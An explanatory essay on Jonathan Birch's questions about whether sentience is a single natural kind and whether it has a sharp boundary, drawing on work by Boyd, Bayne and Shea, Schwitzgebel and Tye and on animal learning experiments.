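# Is Sentience a Natural Kind, and Does It Have a Sharp Boundary? Jonathan Birch's Question

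## What the question means: sentience, natural kinds and borderline cases

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Hardly anyone doubts that humans and other mammals have it. Doubt grows with less familiar candidates, such as fishes, insects, a network of human neurons in a dish, or a computer program. In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) set out a way to make decisions about such cases while the disagreement lasts. Birch, a professor at the London School of Economics, led the 2021 evidence review that brought octopuses, crabs and lobsters under the UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022.

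Two of the disagreements in the book concern the boundary of sentience in any creature. One is whether a term like "conscious experience" picks out one kind of thing in nature or several. The other is whether the line between having experiences and having none is sharp, or whether there are borderline cases where there is no fact about whether a creature has experiences. Birch holds that reasonable people can take either side of each question.

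### Sentience, consciousness and valence

The word "sentience" comes from the Latin *sentire*, to feel, but people use it loosely. In 2022 researchers connected a network of about a million neurons to the video game Pong and reported that its play improved and that it showed sentience. They meant only that it responded to sensory input through adaptive internal processes. Birch objects that all living cells would probably pass that test, including those of a brain-dead person.

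In a more common and more demanding sense, which he calls broad, sentience is the capacity for any conscious experience. The word "consciousness" is also ambiguous. In the 1950s, the philosopher Herbert Feigl distinguished three meanings: raw feeling, human-level intelligence, and having a self that persists over time. The broad sense of sentience concerns only raw feeling, which philosophers now call phenomenal consciousness, a term Ned Block introduced in the 1990s. They usually explain it with a phrase from Thomas Nagel: a state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Nagel's example was a bat hunting by echolocation. A scientist could apparently know everything about the bat's brain and still not know what echolocating is like for the bat.

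Birch admits that this is barely a definition, since it only points at something and relies on the listener to recognise it. He keeps it because every richer definition assumes a theory that part of the field rejects. Defining experiences as non-physical, for instance, would assume an answer to the old dispute over whether they are physical. But a phrase that only points leaves open how many things it refers to, which is why the question of whether sentience is a natural kind arises.

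The narrow sense of sentience, which Birch adopts, adds valence, the property of feeling good or bad. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have speculated that the first nervous systems had a contentless experience, like static on a television screen. An animal with only that static would be sentient in the broad sense, but it would be sentient in the narrow sense only if the static felt pleasant or unpleasant.

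Pain shows how valence differs from the rest of an experience. A good painkiller has to remove the awfulness of pain, but it can leave the sense of where the injury is. Philosophers disagree about what the awfulness consists in. Some treat it as a basic quality of the experience, others as a way of representing something as bad for oneself, and others as a kind of built-in command to get less of the experience. Birch's definition requires only that valence exists. He includes it because ethical theories that differ widely (utilitarianism, a modern descendant of Kant's ethics, Martha Nussbaum's theory of justice) all give special weight to whether an animal's experiences feel good or bad to it.

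Both of Birch's questions about the boundary are, strictly, about phenomenal consciousness. They also apply to sentience because any pleasant or painful feeling is an experience. If there is no fact about whether a worm experiences anything, it cannot be a plain fact that the worm feels pain. Valence might add complications of its own, but philosophers of mind have argued much more about experience than about valence.

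### Three senses of "edge"

Birch uses the word "edge" for three different boundaries. One is the real limit of the class of sentient beings, whether or not anyone ever finds it.

Another boundary is in human confidence, the point at which a creature is so unlike a person that people seriously doubt that it is sentient. Some people reach this point at birds, whose ancestors split from those of mammals somewhere between 170 and 340 million years ago, and others at fishes. Most people have doubts by the time they reach snails, bees and crabs, whose ancestors split from ours at least 560 million years ago.

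Law, medicine and policy also draw practical boundaries, because somebody has to decide. The first draft of the UK's Sentience Act covered only vertebrates. Birch's team reviewed more than three hundred studies and recommended adding all cephalopod molluscs (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish) and all decapod crustaceans (crabs, lobsters, true shrimps), and the government agreed. Brine shrimps, which are crustaceans but not decapods, remained excluded. Officials had asked about only two groups of invertebrates, and a statute needs a definite scope, so the sharpness of this legal line is no evidence about whether sentience itself has a sharp boundary.

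These boundaries can fall in different places, sometimes with horrible results. Kate Bainbridge was 26 when an inflammation of the brain left her unresponsive for about five months. The people treating her presumed that she was unconscious. When she could communicate again, through a keyboard, she described how frightening the suction through her mouth had been, and how she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain. They had put her on the wrong side of the real boundary, in both confidence and practice. The questions about kinds and sharpness concern this real boundary.

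### Natural kinds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind, roughly, as a grouping that reflects the structure of the world rather than the interests of the people doing the sorting. All samples of zinc form such a grouping, but Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar do not. Artificial groupings can still be useful. "Footwear under $100", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, is a useful category, but it reflects a buyer's budget and reveals little about the shoes beyond their price. The word "natural" describes the grouping, not its members, so vitamin C from a factory belongs to the same kind as vitamin C from an orange.

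Members of a natural kind must resemble each other in ways that support further inferences. Sharing a property is not enough; John Stuart Mill observed in the nineteenth century that white things do not form a kind. Once a chemist has identified a metal as gold, she can predict that it will dissolve in mercury at room temperature and resist most acids, because the same atomic structure explains all of these facts. If consciousness is a kind, findings about it in humans might similarly apply to other animals, and some researchers have based a strategy for studying it on that hope.

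Gold is the standard example of a kind with an essence, a property that all members have and nothing else has. Gold's essence is its atomic number, 79, which is the number of protons in each nucleus. Something whose atoms had a different number of protons would not be gold, even if it looked and felt exactly like gold.

Biologists have found no trait that every member of a species has and every outsider lacks, and if they found one, mutation could remove it. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a looser account of natural kinds that fits species. On his account, the members of a kind share many properties from a cluster, but no single property is required. Common causes keep these properties together. In a species, the causes include common ancestry, interbreeding and a shared way of life. Some of them correct deviations. For example, predators tend to eat animals that lose their camouflage,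 which keeps the species' colouring roughly uniform. Boyd therefore called these kinds "homeostatic property clusters", after the self-regulation that keeps a body's temperature steady.

A cluster kind differs from a coincidence in having a common cause. In *Fuzziness in the Mind*, Henry Taylor (2019) applied Boyd's account to perception. He argued that it would count against calling perception a kind if its instances turned out to rest on radically different mechanisms, with no unity even in what those mechanisms do. He describes the account as the dominant view of biological and psychological kinds, and says he knows of nobody who explicitly defends essences for psychological kinds. Birch also has this looser sort of kind in mind. He thinks biology and psychology are too messy to supply necessary and sufficient conditions for consciousness.

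Boyd's account has weaknesses. Human blood groups depend on different genetic mechanisms within a single species, so someone has to decide which mechanisms matter for membership. The philosopher Carl Craver has argued that convention influences where scientists draw the line between one mechanism and another. John Dupré goes further and accepts many overlapping groupings as natural, depending on what the classifier wants to know. Botanists put onions and garlic in the lily family and florists leave them out, and on Dupré's view both are correct. If we fully accepted his view, "one kind or many?" would be a less urgent question, because almost any term would pick out several kinds. The question matters most under a standard like Boyd's, which requires a common cause but not an essence.

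### Borderline cases

A borderline case is one where there is no determinate fact about whether a term applies. Baldness is the textbook example. As Varzi (2003) puts it in *Vagueness*, Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, because the concept doesn't set an exact number of hairs.

Borderline cases are different from matters of degree, though people easily confuse the two. A lamp on a dimmer switch can be bright or very faint, but a faint lamp is still on, and there is a definite point at which it goes off. Experiences also vary in degree. Someone may hear a sound so quiet that they are unsure they heard it. The sound is then a borderline case of being audible, but, as Birch points out, there is definitely something it is like to strain to hear it. So dim, simple or poor experiences do not show that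 the boundary of experience is blurred. It is blurred only if, somewhere on the way down, there is no answer to whether any experience is present. Birch's distinction between shallow and deep gradualism, two views of how consciousness evolved, depends on the difference between degrees and borderline cases.

Ignorance is the other source of confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* separates relative borderline cases, which have an answer that current methods cannot reach, from absolute ones, which no method could settle. Murder inquiries used to stall when the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints and could solve some of them. Those cases were only relatively borderline, because there had always been a fact about who did it. The smallest number of grains that make a heap is an absolute case, because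 no discovery could reveal it.

In practice, it is hard to tell a question that has no answer from one whose answer we don't know. A snake's tail starts where its ribs end, but someone who didn't know this might think there was no answer to where it starts. Most of the present uncertainty about whether crabs or insects are sentient could also be ordinary ignorance. The claim that sentience has a blurred boundary is much stronger. It means that for some possible creature, there would be no yes-or-no answer to whether it is sentient, even once a finished science of consciousness had left nothing more to find out.

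Some philosophers reject the contrast. Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, hold that vagueness is ignorance. On their view, there is an exact number of hairs at which baldness begins, but nobody can know it. In *Vagueness*, Égré (2026) calls the position controversial because it assumes that there is always a fact about whether somebody is tall. He favours an account that combines ignorance with real openness in what words mean. Birch says baldness has no sharp threshold, so in framing his question he assumes that epistemicism is wrong, at least about baldness.

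### One kind or many, sharp or blurred

Four examples from outside the mind show that an answer to one question does not dictate an answer to the other.

| | Sharp edge | Blurred edge |
|---|---|---|
| **One natural kind** | Gold | A biological species |
| **Not one natural kind** | Jade | Baldness |

Gold is a single kind with a sharp boundary, since no atom is halfway between gold and its neighbours in the periodic table. A species is also a single kind, on Boyd's account, but a new species emerges from an old one over many generations, and there need not be a first generation that belongs to it. The word "jade" covers two kinds, the minerals jadeite and nephrite, each with its own chemistry. Baldness has a blurred boundary and is not a natural kind. It can result from age, illness or shaving, and knowing that a man is bald supports few other conclusions about him.

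Birch asks whether conscious experience is one kind or many in section 3.3 of his book and whether there are borderline cases in section 3.7, and he lists these as separate disagreements in his chapter summary. The two questions also don't divide the same people, since he raises the one about kinds among materialists, who hold that experience has a physical basis, and presents the one about sharpness as a further axis of disagreement.

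Some philosophers have had a reason to tie being a natural kind to having a sharp boundary. Brian Ellis required natural kinds to be categorically distinct, with no smooth passage from one to the next. Chlorine has seventeen protons and argon has eighteen, for example, and no atom can have a number in between. Ellis reasoned that if one kind shaded into another, people would have to decide where to draw the line, and the kinds would then depend on that decision rather than on nature. His requirement suits chemistry but would exclude species, and anyone who accepts cluster kinds has already given it up. Boyd expected some things to show only part of a kind's cluster of properties, with no rational way to decide whether they belong. Taylor adds that even a kind with an essence can be vague, since it can be vague whether a thing has the essential property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy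 notes that some clusters do have exact boundaries, because the laws of physics hold their properties together so tightly.

The two questions are connected in one way. Suppose that "conscious" refers equally to two different brain functions, and that some animal has one of them fully and the other not at all. Both functions have sharp boundaries, yet there is no fact about whether the animal is conscious. This resembles a borderline case but calls for a different remedy. A jeweller who asks whether a stone is jade can ask instead which mineral it is, and get an answer based on chemistry. For baldness there is no better question to ask. We can only choose a cutoff, and 10,000 hairs would be as arbitrary as 10,001.

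## Does sentience pick out one kind or several?

Nobody has yet established whether conscious experience is one kind, like gold, or more than one, like jade. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong 2025), a review of Birch's book and two others, lists "which kinds it divides into" among the things we don't know about consciousness.

Materialists give two sorts of answer. On the single-kind view, phenomenal consciousness is one natural kind, which causes a range of abilities in creatures that have it. On the many-kinds view, the term refers indeterminately to two or more kinds that can occur separately, and scientists will eventually want more precise words. In *The Mind-Body Problem*, the third chapter of *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch counts most current scientific theories as versions of the single-kind view, because each identifies consciousness with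 one distinctive kind of computation. For example, global workspace theory identifies it with broadcasting information across the brain, and recurrent processing theory identifies it with feedback loops, such as those in the visual areas. The single-kind view could be right even if all of these theories are wrong.

### The natural-kind strategy

In *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, the philosophers Tim Bayne and Nicholas Shea (2021) work out how scientists could look for such a kind, using the history of hepatitis as their model. Doctors once diagnosed hepatitis from jaundice, fever and an examination of the abdomen. Investigators then noticed that one variety spread in outbreaks, while another took longer to appear and was linked to blood transfusions. They traced these patterns to viruses, and doctors can now trust a test for the virus over the symptoms.

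Applied to consciousness, the strategy has five steps:

1. Start with people who can report their experiences. Shea (2012), in *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind*, accepts four sorts of starting evidence: what people say they perceive, deliberate responses such as pressing a button, other voluntary actions that use the information, and conscious memory of it later.
2. Collect more markers and check which of them occur together more often than chance would predict.
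3. Look for whatever causes the clustering. It could be a way of processing information, which a different sort of brain might share, or something specific to how neurons work or how human brains are built.
4. Identify consciousness with that underlying property.
5. Test for the property in beings that cannot report, such as infants, brain-damaged patients, other animals and AI systems.

One possible marker for the second step comes from a word game. Experimenters briefly show someone the word "frigid", then the letters "fri", and ask for any other word that begins that way. People who consciously saw "frigid" can avoid it and answer "fright". Experimenters can also mask the word by showing something else so soon before or after it that people don't consciously see it. In that case, people tend to answer "frigid".

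Shea uses the history of genetics to argue that a method that begins with reports can still discover experiences that people cannot report. Biologists first identified genes through Mendel's patterns of inheritance, later found that DNA produces those patterns, and now recognise genes that don't follow them. He also proves that a scientist can, without contradiction, treat whatever makes information available for report as a very good sign of experience and still trust a newer test in the unusual cases where the two conflict.

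The strategy does not guarantee a single kind. In the hepatitis case it led to the discovery of several viruses, so one word turned out to cover several diseases. Bayne and Shea accept that their approach fails if no natural kind corresponds even roughly to consciousness, and they regard whether one does as an open question. Shea had earlier left "for another day" the question of what to say if the markers pointed to many kinds.

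### From humans to bees

In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Birch (2020) proposed a related way to study animals whose brains are very unlike ours. It rests on the hypothesis that perceiving a stimulus consciously, rather than unconsciously, makes a cluster of cognitive abilities possible or easier. Birch calls this the facilitation hypothesis. It is compatible with most theories of consciousness, but not with the view that conscious perception makes no difference to what a creature can do.

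A single ability would be weak evidence of sentience. Nematode worms with 302 neurons can learn to avoid harmful things, and so can a rat's spinal cord after researchers disconnect it from the brain. Birch therefore looks for several abilities that appear and disappear together, and he suggests three candidates from research on humans.

- **Trace conditioning.** People hear a tone and, about a second later, feel a puff of air aimed at the eye. They learn to time a blink to the puff only if they are aware of how the tone and the puff are related. If the two overlap, which makes it delay conditioning, they seem to learn without this awareness, though some researchers dispute that.
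- **Rapid reversal learning.** Arrowheads on a screen predict where a target will appear, and then the experimenters reverse the rule. People who consciously saw the arrowheads adapted within a block of 100 trials. People who saw only masked arrowheads did not.
- **Cross-modal learning.** This means connecting information from different senses, such as a smell and a shape. Evidence that it depends on consciousness in humans is inconclusive.

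Bees have about a million neurons and show at least part of this cluster. After learning that one colour means nectar and another means none, they quickly learn the opposite when experimenters swap the colours. Honey bees learned to associate an odour with sugar that arrived about five seconds later, though there was no evidence that they had learned the length of the gap. In another experiment, bumblebees waited longer for a second reward when the usual delay was longer (6, 12 or 36 seconds). Bumblebees that had found sugar at a cross-shaped pattern of scent later preferred cross-shaped patterns they could only see.

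A sceptic can still say that a bee might do all of this without experiencing anything. To test this, Birch proposes trying masking on bees. Without verbal reports, it is hard to know whether a mask has worked. But if the same procedure switched off all three abilities and left simpler kinds of learning intact, as Birch expects it would in humans, that would be evidence both that the mask had worked and that the abilities involved consciousness. In 2020 nobody had such evidence for bees, and Birch took no side on whether insects are conscious.

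Overgaard (2021), in *Insect Consciousness*, points out that Birch's hypothesis and the natural-kind strategy make sense only if very different physical structures can produce the same mental state. If experience requires a particular structure in the human brain, nothing a bee does could be evidence that the bee has experiences.

### Objections from Phillips and Taylor

Phillips (2018), in *The Methodological Puzzle of Phenomenal Consciousness*, objected that researchers disagree from the outset about how to measure consciousness. Their initial choice of evidence might even determine how many clusters they find. Bayne and Shea reply that nearly everyone accepts verbal report, intentional action and memory for events as evidence. They expect that groups with different starting lists would converge as they added markers, if there is a kind to converge on, but they admit that nobody can know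 this without trying. Their reply shows that the research can begin, but it does less to answer the worry about the number of clusters, which Birch's question depends on.

Even two clear clusters of markers would be open to interpretation. Suppose some markers depended on local feedback loops in the brain and others on making information available to the whole brain. Shea would take this as some evidence that the local loops are the experience and that global availability allows us to report it. Phillips suggests that the local loops could equally be a stage before consciousness. Shea acknowledges that possibility and thinks further evidence could help decide between the two interpretations.

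Henry Taylor (2022), in *Consciousness as a natural kind and the methodological puzzle of consciousness*, describes a hypothetical case in which the strategy gives the wrong answer. In it, global broadcasting and local feedback loops are both instances of consciousness, but broadcasting causes all the markers that researchers accept. The loops also have detectable effects, which researchers have wrongly classified as unconscious. Researchers will therefore trace their markers to broadcasting, identify consciousness with it, and conclude that they have found a single kind. Looking for further effects of broadcasting will not correct the mistake, because the loops cause the missing markers.

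Such mistakes are easy to imagine. Delay conditioning usually counts as unconscious, but some psychologists think the experimenters' criterion for awareness was too strict. In the word game, people who repeat the forbidden word may have seen it but lacked confidence in what they saw, since they avoid it more often when offered money. Counting every candidate as a marker would not solve the problem, because researchers would then risk treating unconscious processes as conscious.

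Taylor claims that his scenario is realistic, not that it is true, and that the strategy would fail in it. The scenario also differs slightly from the many-kinds view that Birch discusses. In Taylor's scenario both kinds are conscious, just as jadeite and nephrite are both jade, whereas on the many-kinds view a creature with only one of the kinds is neither definitely conscious nor definitely not.

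### The case for many kinds

Daniel Dennett illustrated the many-kinds view with a card trick called The Tuned Deck. Spectators tried to work out how it was done, and whenever they came close, the magician switched to a different method. The word "The" in the name misled them into looking for a single trick when there were many. Dennett thought that "consciousness" is similarly one name for many processes that together produce its seemingly miraculous powers.

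The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider argue that the word "consciousness" conflates two kinds. The first, C1, is the selection of information for broadcast across the brain, which makes it available for reasoning and report. The second, C2, is the brain's monitoring of its own computations, which produces a sense of being certain or mistaken. Someone who reads a road sign and plans a route from it is using C1, and if she also feels unsure that she read it correctly, she is using C2 as well.

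Bayne and Shea accept that science sometimes has to split a concept, as it did when Joseph Black clearly distinguished heat from temperature. But they think Dehaene's group has given no good argument that C1 and C2 are parts of what people originally meant by consciousness. The two would have to account for everything we wanted to explain, and being easier to measure is not enough.

A many-kinds materialist can reply that the sense of something left over is mistaken. Birch compares the debate to one among the residents of a town, who have argued for years about "what it's like around here". One has a theory of the local economy, another of the architecture and another of the local government. Each theory is a good account of something real, but the residents keep fighting over which captures the true essence of what it's like. They would have no reason to continue unless they secretly believed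 the town had some extra property that none of their theories describe. On the many-kinds view, rival theorists of consciousness are in the same position and could stop arguing. Birch finds this view attractive, but he has an objection about ethics.

### Which kind would matter morally?

Birch's argument against the many-kinds view can be set out in four steps:

1. Sentience matters morally, and phenomenal consciousness is an essential part of it.
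2. "Phenomenal consciousness" points at several kinds, such as C1 and C2, without singling one out.
3. No further fact determines which of them is feeling.
4. So nothing about consciousness settles which kind carries the moral weight.

The third step rules out the natural response that the weight belongs to whichever kind is actually felt, because on the many-kinds view "felt" is just as indeterminate as "conscious". Anyone who claims there is a further fact about which kind is the real feeling has abandoned the view, and Birch thinks they have become a dualist.

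With two kinds, there are four possible rules. They agree about a being that has both C1 and C2 but differ about beings that have only one.

| What carries the weight | Does a being with only C1 count? | Does a being with only C2 count? |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Yes | No |
| C2 | No | Yes |
| Either | Yes | Yes |
| Both together | No | No |

Suppose an animal has C1 without C2. Information about an injury is broadcast across its whole brain, so it guards the wound, remembers the place and changes its plans, but it never registers how sure it is of anything. Denying this animal moral weight seems harsh, which counts against requiring C2, whether alone or together with C1. Suppose also that a computer program has only C2, so it checks its own calculations for errors but doesn't broadcast information globally. Giving it moral weight seems excessive, which counts against the view that either kind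 is enough. The remaining option is to base moral weight on C1. But the animal seems to matter because we suppose that its injury hurts, and a many-kinds materialist cannot say that C1 is the kind that hurts, so she would need some other reason to care about broadcasting.

Birch sees no acceptable way to choose. This is a challenge rather than a proof, since someone could still defend one of the rules with a moral argument that does not rely on feeling. The choice would have large effects, because C1 and C2 probably occur in different sets of animals and a future AI system might have one without the other.

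### Birds, fish, insects and octopuses

*Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* (Birch 2022), published two years before the book, gives a more detailed argument. The competing candidates in that paper are a single function and the neurons that carry it out in human brains. The idea comes from the philosopher David Papineau.

Birch targets a common form of materialism, which holds that experience is physical but that nobody could work this out from the concept of experience alone. These materialists think many of our beliefs about experience are false, such as the belief that it cannot be reduced to anything physical, so those beliefs cannot explain what the term "experience" refers to. The explanation has to come from how we use the term. I apply it to seeing a blue sky but not to digesting breakfast, and on this view it refers to whatever property separates the states I apply it to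 from the rest.

The term "sentience" could refer to at least two properties. One is a function, such as making information available across the brain, which Birch calls F. The other, N, is the neural mechanism that performs this function in humans. F and N always occur together in humans, so our use of the term fits both equally well. Some other animals probably have F without N. The human mechanism seems to involve the neocortex, which evolved after the ancestors of mammals had separated from other lineages, so N is probably confined to mammals. Many birds, fish and invertebrates might have F, and so might future AI systems.

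Shea had suggested a way to choose between such candidates. Suppose someone uses "that sort of neighbourhood" for places that all have little poverty and few guns. If she uses the phrase to predict that litter will soon disappear, and low poverty explains why she is right, then the phrase refers to low poverty. Similarly, "conscious" would refer to the property that explains why the predictions we make with the word succeed, such as the prediction that people will remember what they consciously saw.

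Birch replies that F and N are not separate in the way that poverty and guns are, because N is how F happens in us. Every successful prediction can be explained well in terms of functions and also in terms of neurons. We could separate the two only by studying creatures that have F but not N, and we would already have to know that those creatures are conscious to count predictions about their experiences as successful.

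The same difficulty affects the last step of the natural-kind strategy. Bayne and Shea hope that once scientists understand what causes the cluster, they will see which human features are incidental, just as chemists learned that nitrogen doesn't have to be a gas. If Papineau is right, no experiment on humans could show that the function is essential and the neurons are incidental.

Birch then adds a moral premise. If a being consciously experiences its interests being met or frustrated, those interests deserve higher priority than those of a being that behaves similarly but has no experiences. It follows that there is no fact about whether the interests of many birds, fish, crabs, insects and octopuses deserve the higher priority.

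In an experiment by Robyn Crook, octopuses injected with acetic acid groomed the injured spot until they received a local anaesthetic. They later avoided the chamber where they had received the injection and preferred the one where they had received relief. If Birch's argument is right, the question of whether such an octopus feels pain may have no answer, and the same would be true for a chicken or a salmon. This indeterminacy could cover most of the animal kingdom, whereas ordinary borderline cases would probably involve few species.

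People still have to decide how to treat these animals, and Birch considers four rules for doing so.

- **Choose freely, then be consistent.** Someone may treat the animals as conscious or as non-conscious, provided that she sticks to her choice. One arbitrary decision would then settle how she treats everything from birds to robots.
- **Treat them exactly like conscious animals whenever they might suffer.** This gives no priority to a being that is definitely conscious, even when we can save only one of two beings from torture.
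- **Protect them, but always put definitely conscious animals first.** This favours mammals simply because their neurons are like ours.
- **Protect them, but give definitely conscious animals extra weight.** This has the same bias, and somebody would have to find a non-arbitrary number for the extra weight.

To show what is wrong with the bias, Birch imagines birds that evolve human-level intelligence and reflect on their experiences. Their word for consciousness would be indeterminate between F and the neural mechanism in bird brains. By the same reasoning, they could give human suffering lower priority than their own.

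### Denying that consciousness has a special role

Some philosophers escape these problems by rejecting the moral premise. In *Ethics Without Sentience* (2022), Kammerer argues that if materialism is true, phenomenal consciousness probably has no particular moral significance. Leonard Dung has explored the same option, and Peter Carruthers supports it. According to an online summary also titled *Ethics without sentience*, one of Kammerer's arguments starts from the claim that people thought sentience special because the value of feelings seemed obvious from introspection. But if materialism is true, introspection systematically misrepresents experience, so we have much less reason to trust it about value.

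Something else would then have to be what matters morally, and one candidate is valence without consciousness. On Carruthers's account, a valenced state represents something as good or bad and need not be conscious. There is some evidence for this in humans. In one experiment, larger sums of money motivated people more than smaller ones, even when the sums appeared too briefly for people to see them consciously. If all valenced states matter equally, whether conscious or not, it makes no moral difference which kind "consciousness" refers to.

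Birch answers that an AI system with valenced states would then have interests on a par with those of any other being with such states, even if it definitely experienced nothing. He finds this unpalatable. Reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from rewards, already represent value in some sense, but most people think these algorithms experience nothing and that representing value gives them no moral claims. A defender could avoid the result by giving non-conscious states less weight, but that would restore a special role for consciousness and bring back the question of which kind has that role.

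The many-kinds view could be true even if it is awkward for ethics. An unwelcome consequence can be evidence against a moral view, since people commonly test moral views against their judgements about particular cases, but the many-kinds view is a claim about brains and about what a word refers to. Birch accepts this, writing in the 2022 paper that to reject a theory of mind because its consequences are bleak "would be wishful thinking". He concludes only that we may have a reason to hope that some other view is true, and he allows that the alternatives may have worse problems.

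## Is there a sharp line between sentient and non-sentient?

If the earliest living things had no experiences, animals with experiences descended from ancestors without them. Birch distinguishes two accounts of how this could have happened. Both accept that rich experience, such as a mammal's, evolved gradually. On shallow gradualism, the step from no experience to the most minimal experience was still sharp, so some animal was the first to experience anything. On deep gradualism, even that step passed through borderline cases.

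Shallow gradualists have in mind a sharp step much smaller than one from a mother with no experiences to offspring with a mind like ours, which can sound absurd. Ginsburg and Jablonka's idea of contentless static gives a rough picture of this smaller step. In a dark room, people can see some visual noise while trying to make out the furniture, and can then imagine the noise without any furniture. The comparison is imperfect, since even visual noise looks like something. Ginsburg and Jablonka suggest that the static began as a by-product of the electrical activity of nerve cells, and that natural selection gradually added content to it.

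The same question arises within a single life. A patient coming round from general anaesthesia might start having experiences at a definite moment, or might pass through a borderline period. Birch points out that someone could consistently hold that evolution passed through borderline cases but that waking up has a sharp boundary, or the reverse. Different answers for anaesthesia and coma would be harder to justify, because the brain emerges from them in similar ways.

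### Schwitzgebel's four options

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, argues for borderline cases by elimination. One of these four options must be true:

1. Nothing is conscious.
2. Everything is conscious.
3. Some things are conscious and others are not, with a sharp line between them.
4. Some things are borderline cases.

He rejects the first three, on the assumption that consciousness depends on ordinary biological or functional processes.

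People who accept the first option usually mean that the philosophers' concept of consciousness is flawed, perhaps because it implies something non-physical. Schwitzgebel replies that they still need a word for what separates a felt pinch from the unfelt processes that keep us balanced as we walk. We can then ask, he says, whether this property has a sharp boundary. They could object that he has changed the subject, since a blurred boundary for the replacement concept would not show that experience itself has a blurred boundary.

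The second option, panpsychism, conflicts with the common belief that a lone electron has no experiences. It also may not avoid the question, because even if every electron is conscious, we can still ask whether every pair of electrons is. If every possible combination of particles is conscious, then the number of conscious systems that each particle in your body belongs to has roughly 10⁷⁹ digits. If only some combinations are, there must again be either a sharp line or borderline cases. A few panpsychists might accept every combination. Philip Goff reverses the argument by rejecting borderline experience and accepting panpsychism instead. Schwitzgebel's argument by elimination has little force against someone with those priorities.

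Against the third option, Schwitzgebel observes that most theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees, such as how widely the brain shares information or, in trace conditioning, how long a gap an animal can bridge between the tone and the puff of air. Nothing in these theories supports an exact answer to how wide the sharing or how long the gap must be for an animal to be conscious.

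Gradual causes can have sudden effects, though. Water cools steadily and then freezes, and consciousness might appear in the same way once some brain process reaches a critical size. Schwitzgebel replies that freezing takes time, so even this model allows a brief in-between state. Freezing also changes many properties at once. If consciousness began this way, other abilities should appear with it, but he finds no sign that they always do. People report dreams from several stages of sleep, some patients are apparently conscious under general anaesthesia, and the brain's networks do not all change together. Animals also show roughly a continuum of abilities. If consciousness could begin without changing much else, it would have little effect on what an animal does, and we could learn little about it from tests of behaviour or brain activity.

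The sharp line is easier to defend if the step across it is tiny. Having a penny is definitely different from having no money, but it barely changes what you can buy. Schwitzgebel calls this position the Luminous Penny View. It amounts to shallow gradualism, and it explains why we observe no sudden change in abilities. He objects that no animal seems suited to having so little experience. A lizard has complex vision, so if it is conscious at all, it presumably experiences more than a grey dot, and the same goes for ants and snails. If we keep looking for something simple enough, we end up close to panpsychism. If we stop sooner, we have to accept that some animal has rich senses but almost no experience, which he finds odd.

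Research on blindsight makes that combination less odd. Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, describes working with Helen, a monkey whose primary visual cortex had been surgically removed. After seven years she could run around a complex arena, avoid obstacles and pick up peanuts. DB, a human patient with similar damage, could guess the location and shape of objects he insisted he could not see. Birch (2021), in *The hatching of consciousness*, reports that most researchers still think blindsight is unconscious vision, though a minority think it is degraded conscious vision. If the majority is right, an animal could use its eyes well while experiencing very little.

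Schwitzgebel suggests several possible borderline cases, depending on which theory of consciousness is correct, but does not commit himself to any of them. They include land snails, human fetuses at some stage of development, and single perceptions in people who are definitely awake. For example, most people consciously see a picture shown for 200 milliseconds before a mask, but most do not if it is shown for 30. Some perceptions of pictures shown for durations in between might be borderline.

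### Can we conceive of a borderline case?

The main argument against borderline cases of sentience is that nobody can conceive of one. We can imagine that a snail feels something or that it feels nothing, but when we try to imagine something in between, we seem to imagine a faint feeling, which is still a feeling.

Michael Antony, in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008), set out four conditions for conceiving of borderline cases and argued that consciousness cannot meet all of them. One condition is that we can imagine a gradual series running from clear non-examples to clear examples. We can do this for baldness by varying the amount of hair, but Antony thinks there is nothing suitable to vary for consciousness. Having a point of view is unsuitable because it already implies having experiences, and features of the brain are unsuitable because our concept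 of experience leaves open whether experience is physical.

Jonathan Simon (2017), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, argues that every borderline case must have a description that shows a competent speaker why it is borderline. "Five feet ten" is such a description for "tall" applied to ordinary European men. But if we can conceive of zombies, creatures physically identical to us that have no experiences, then any physical description might fit a creature that definitely has no experiences, so no physical description can show that a case is borderline. Descriptions of experience, such as an account of slowly falling asleep, don't help because they are compatible with a sharp cutoff. Simon concludes that "phenomenally conscious" has no borderline cases.

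Michael Tye has defended both sides of this question. His earlier work treated consciousness as vague, as Schwitzgebel recalls in a blog post, *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021). In 1996 Tye illustrated this with a tone that slowly fades into silence. He rejected the example in his 2021 book, *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*. He now thinks the listener consciously hears throughout and is hearing silence by the end.

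Tye's book presents a paradox. If consciousness depends on physical processes, it must be vague, because those processes come in degrees. But it cannot be vague, because we cannot conceive of a borderline case of it. To resolve this, Tye proposes that the basic particles of matter have a contentless form of consciousness, which he calls consciousness*. A complex creature inherits it when its parts form representations that are "poised" to guide action and thought. A rock has no such representations, so the rock as a whole has no experiences.

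Tye admits that it can be vague whether a representation is poised. Schwitzgebel takes this to mean that, on Tye's own view, there may still be no fact about whether an animal is conscious. David Papineau, reviewing the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that it would be arbitrary for some of these borderline arrangements to inherit consciousness* and others not to, and that Tye had criticised other physicalist theories for the same arbitrariness. Papineau thinks it would have been simpler to accept that consciousness is vague. In the nineteenth century, many people would have said that life has no borderline cases, because a thing either has a vital force or lacks it. Biologists no longer believe in a vital force, and they can treat viruses as borderline.

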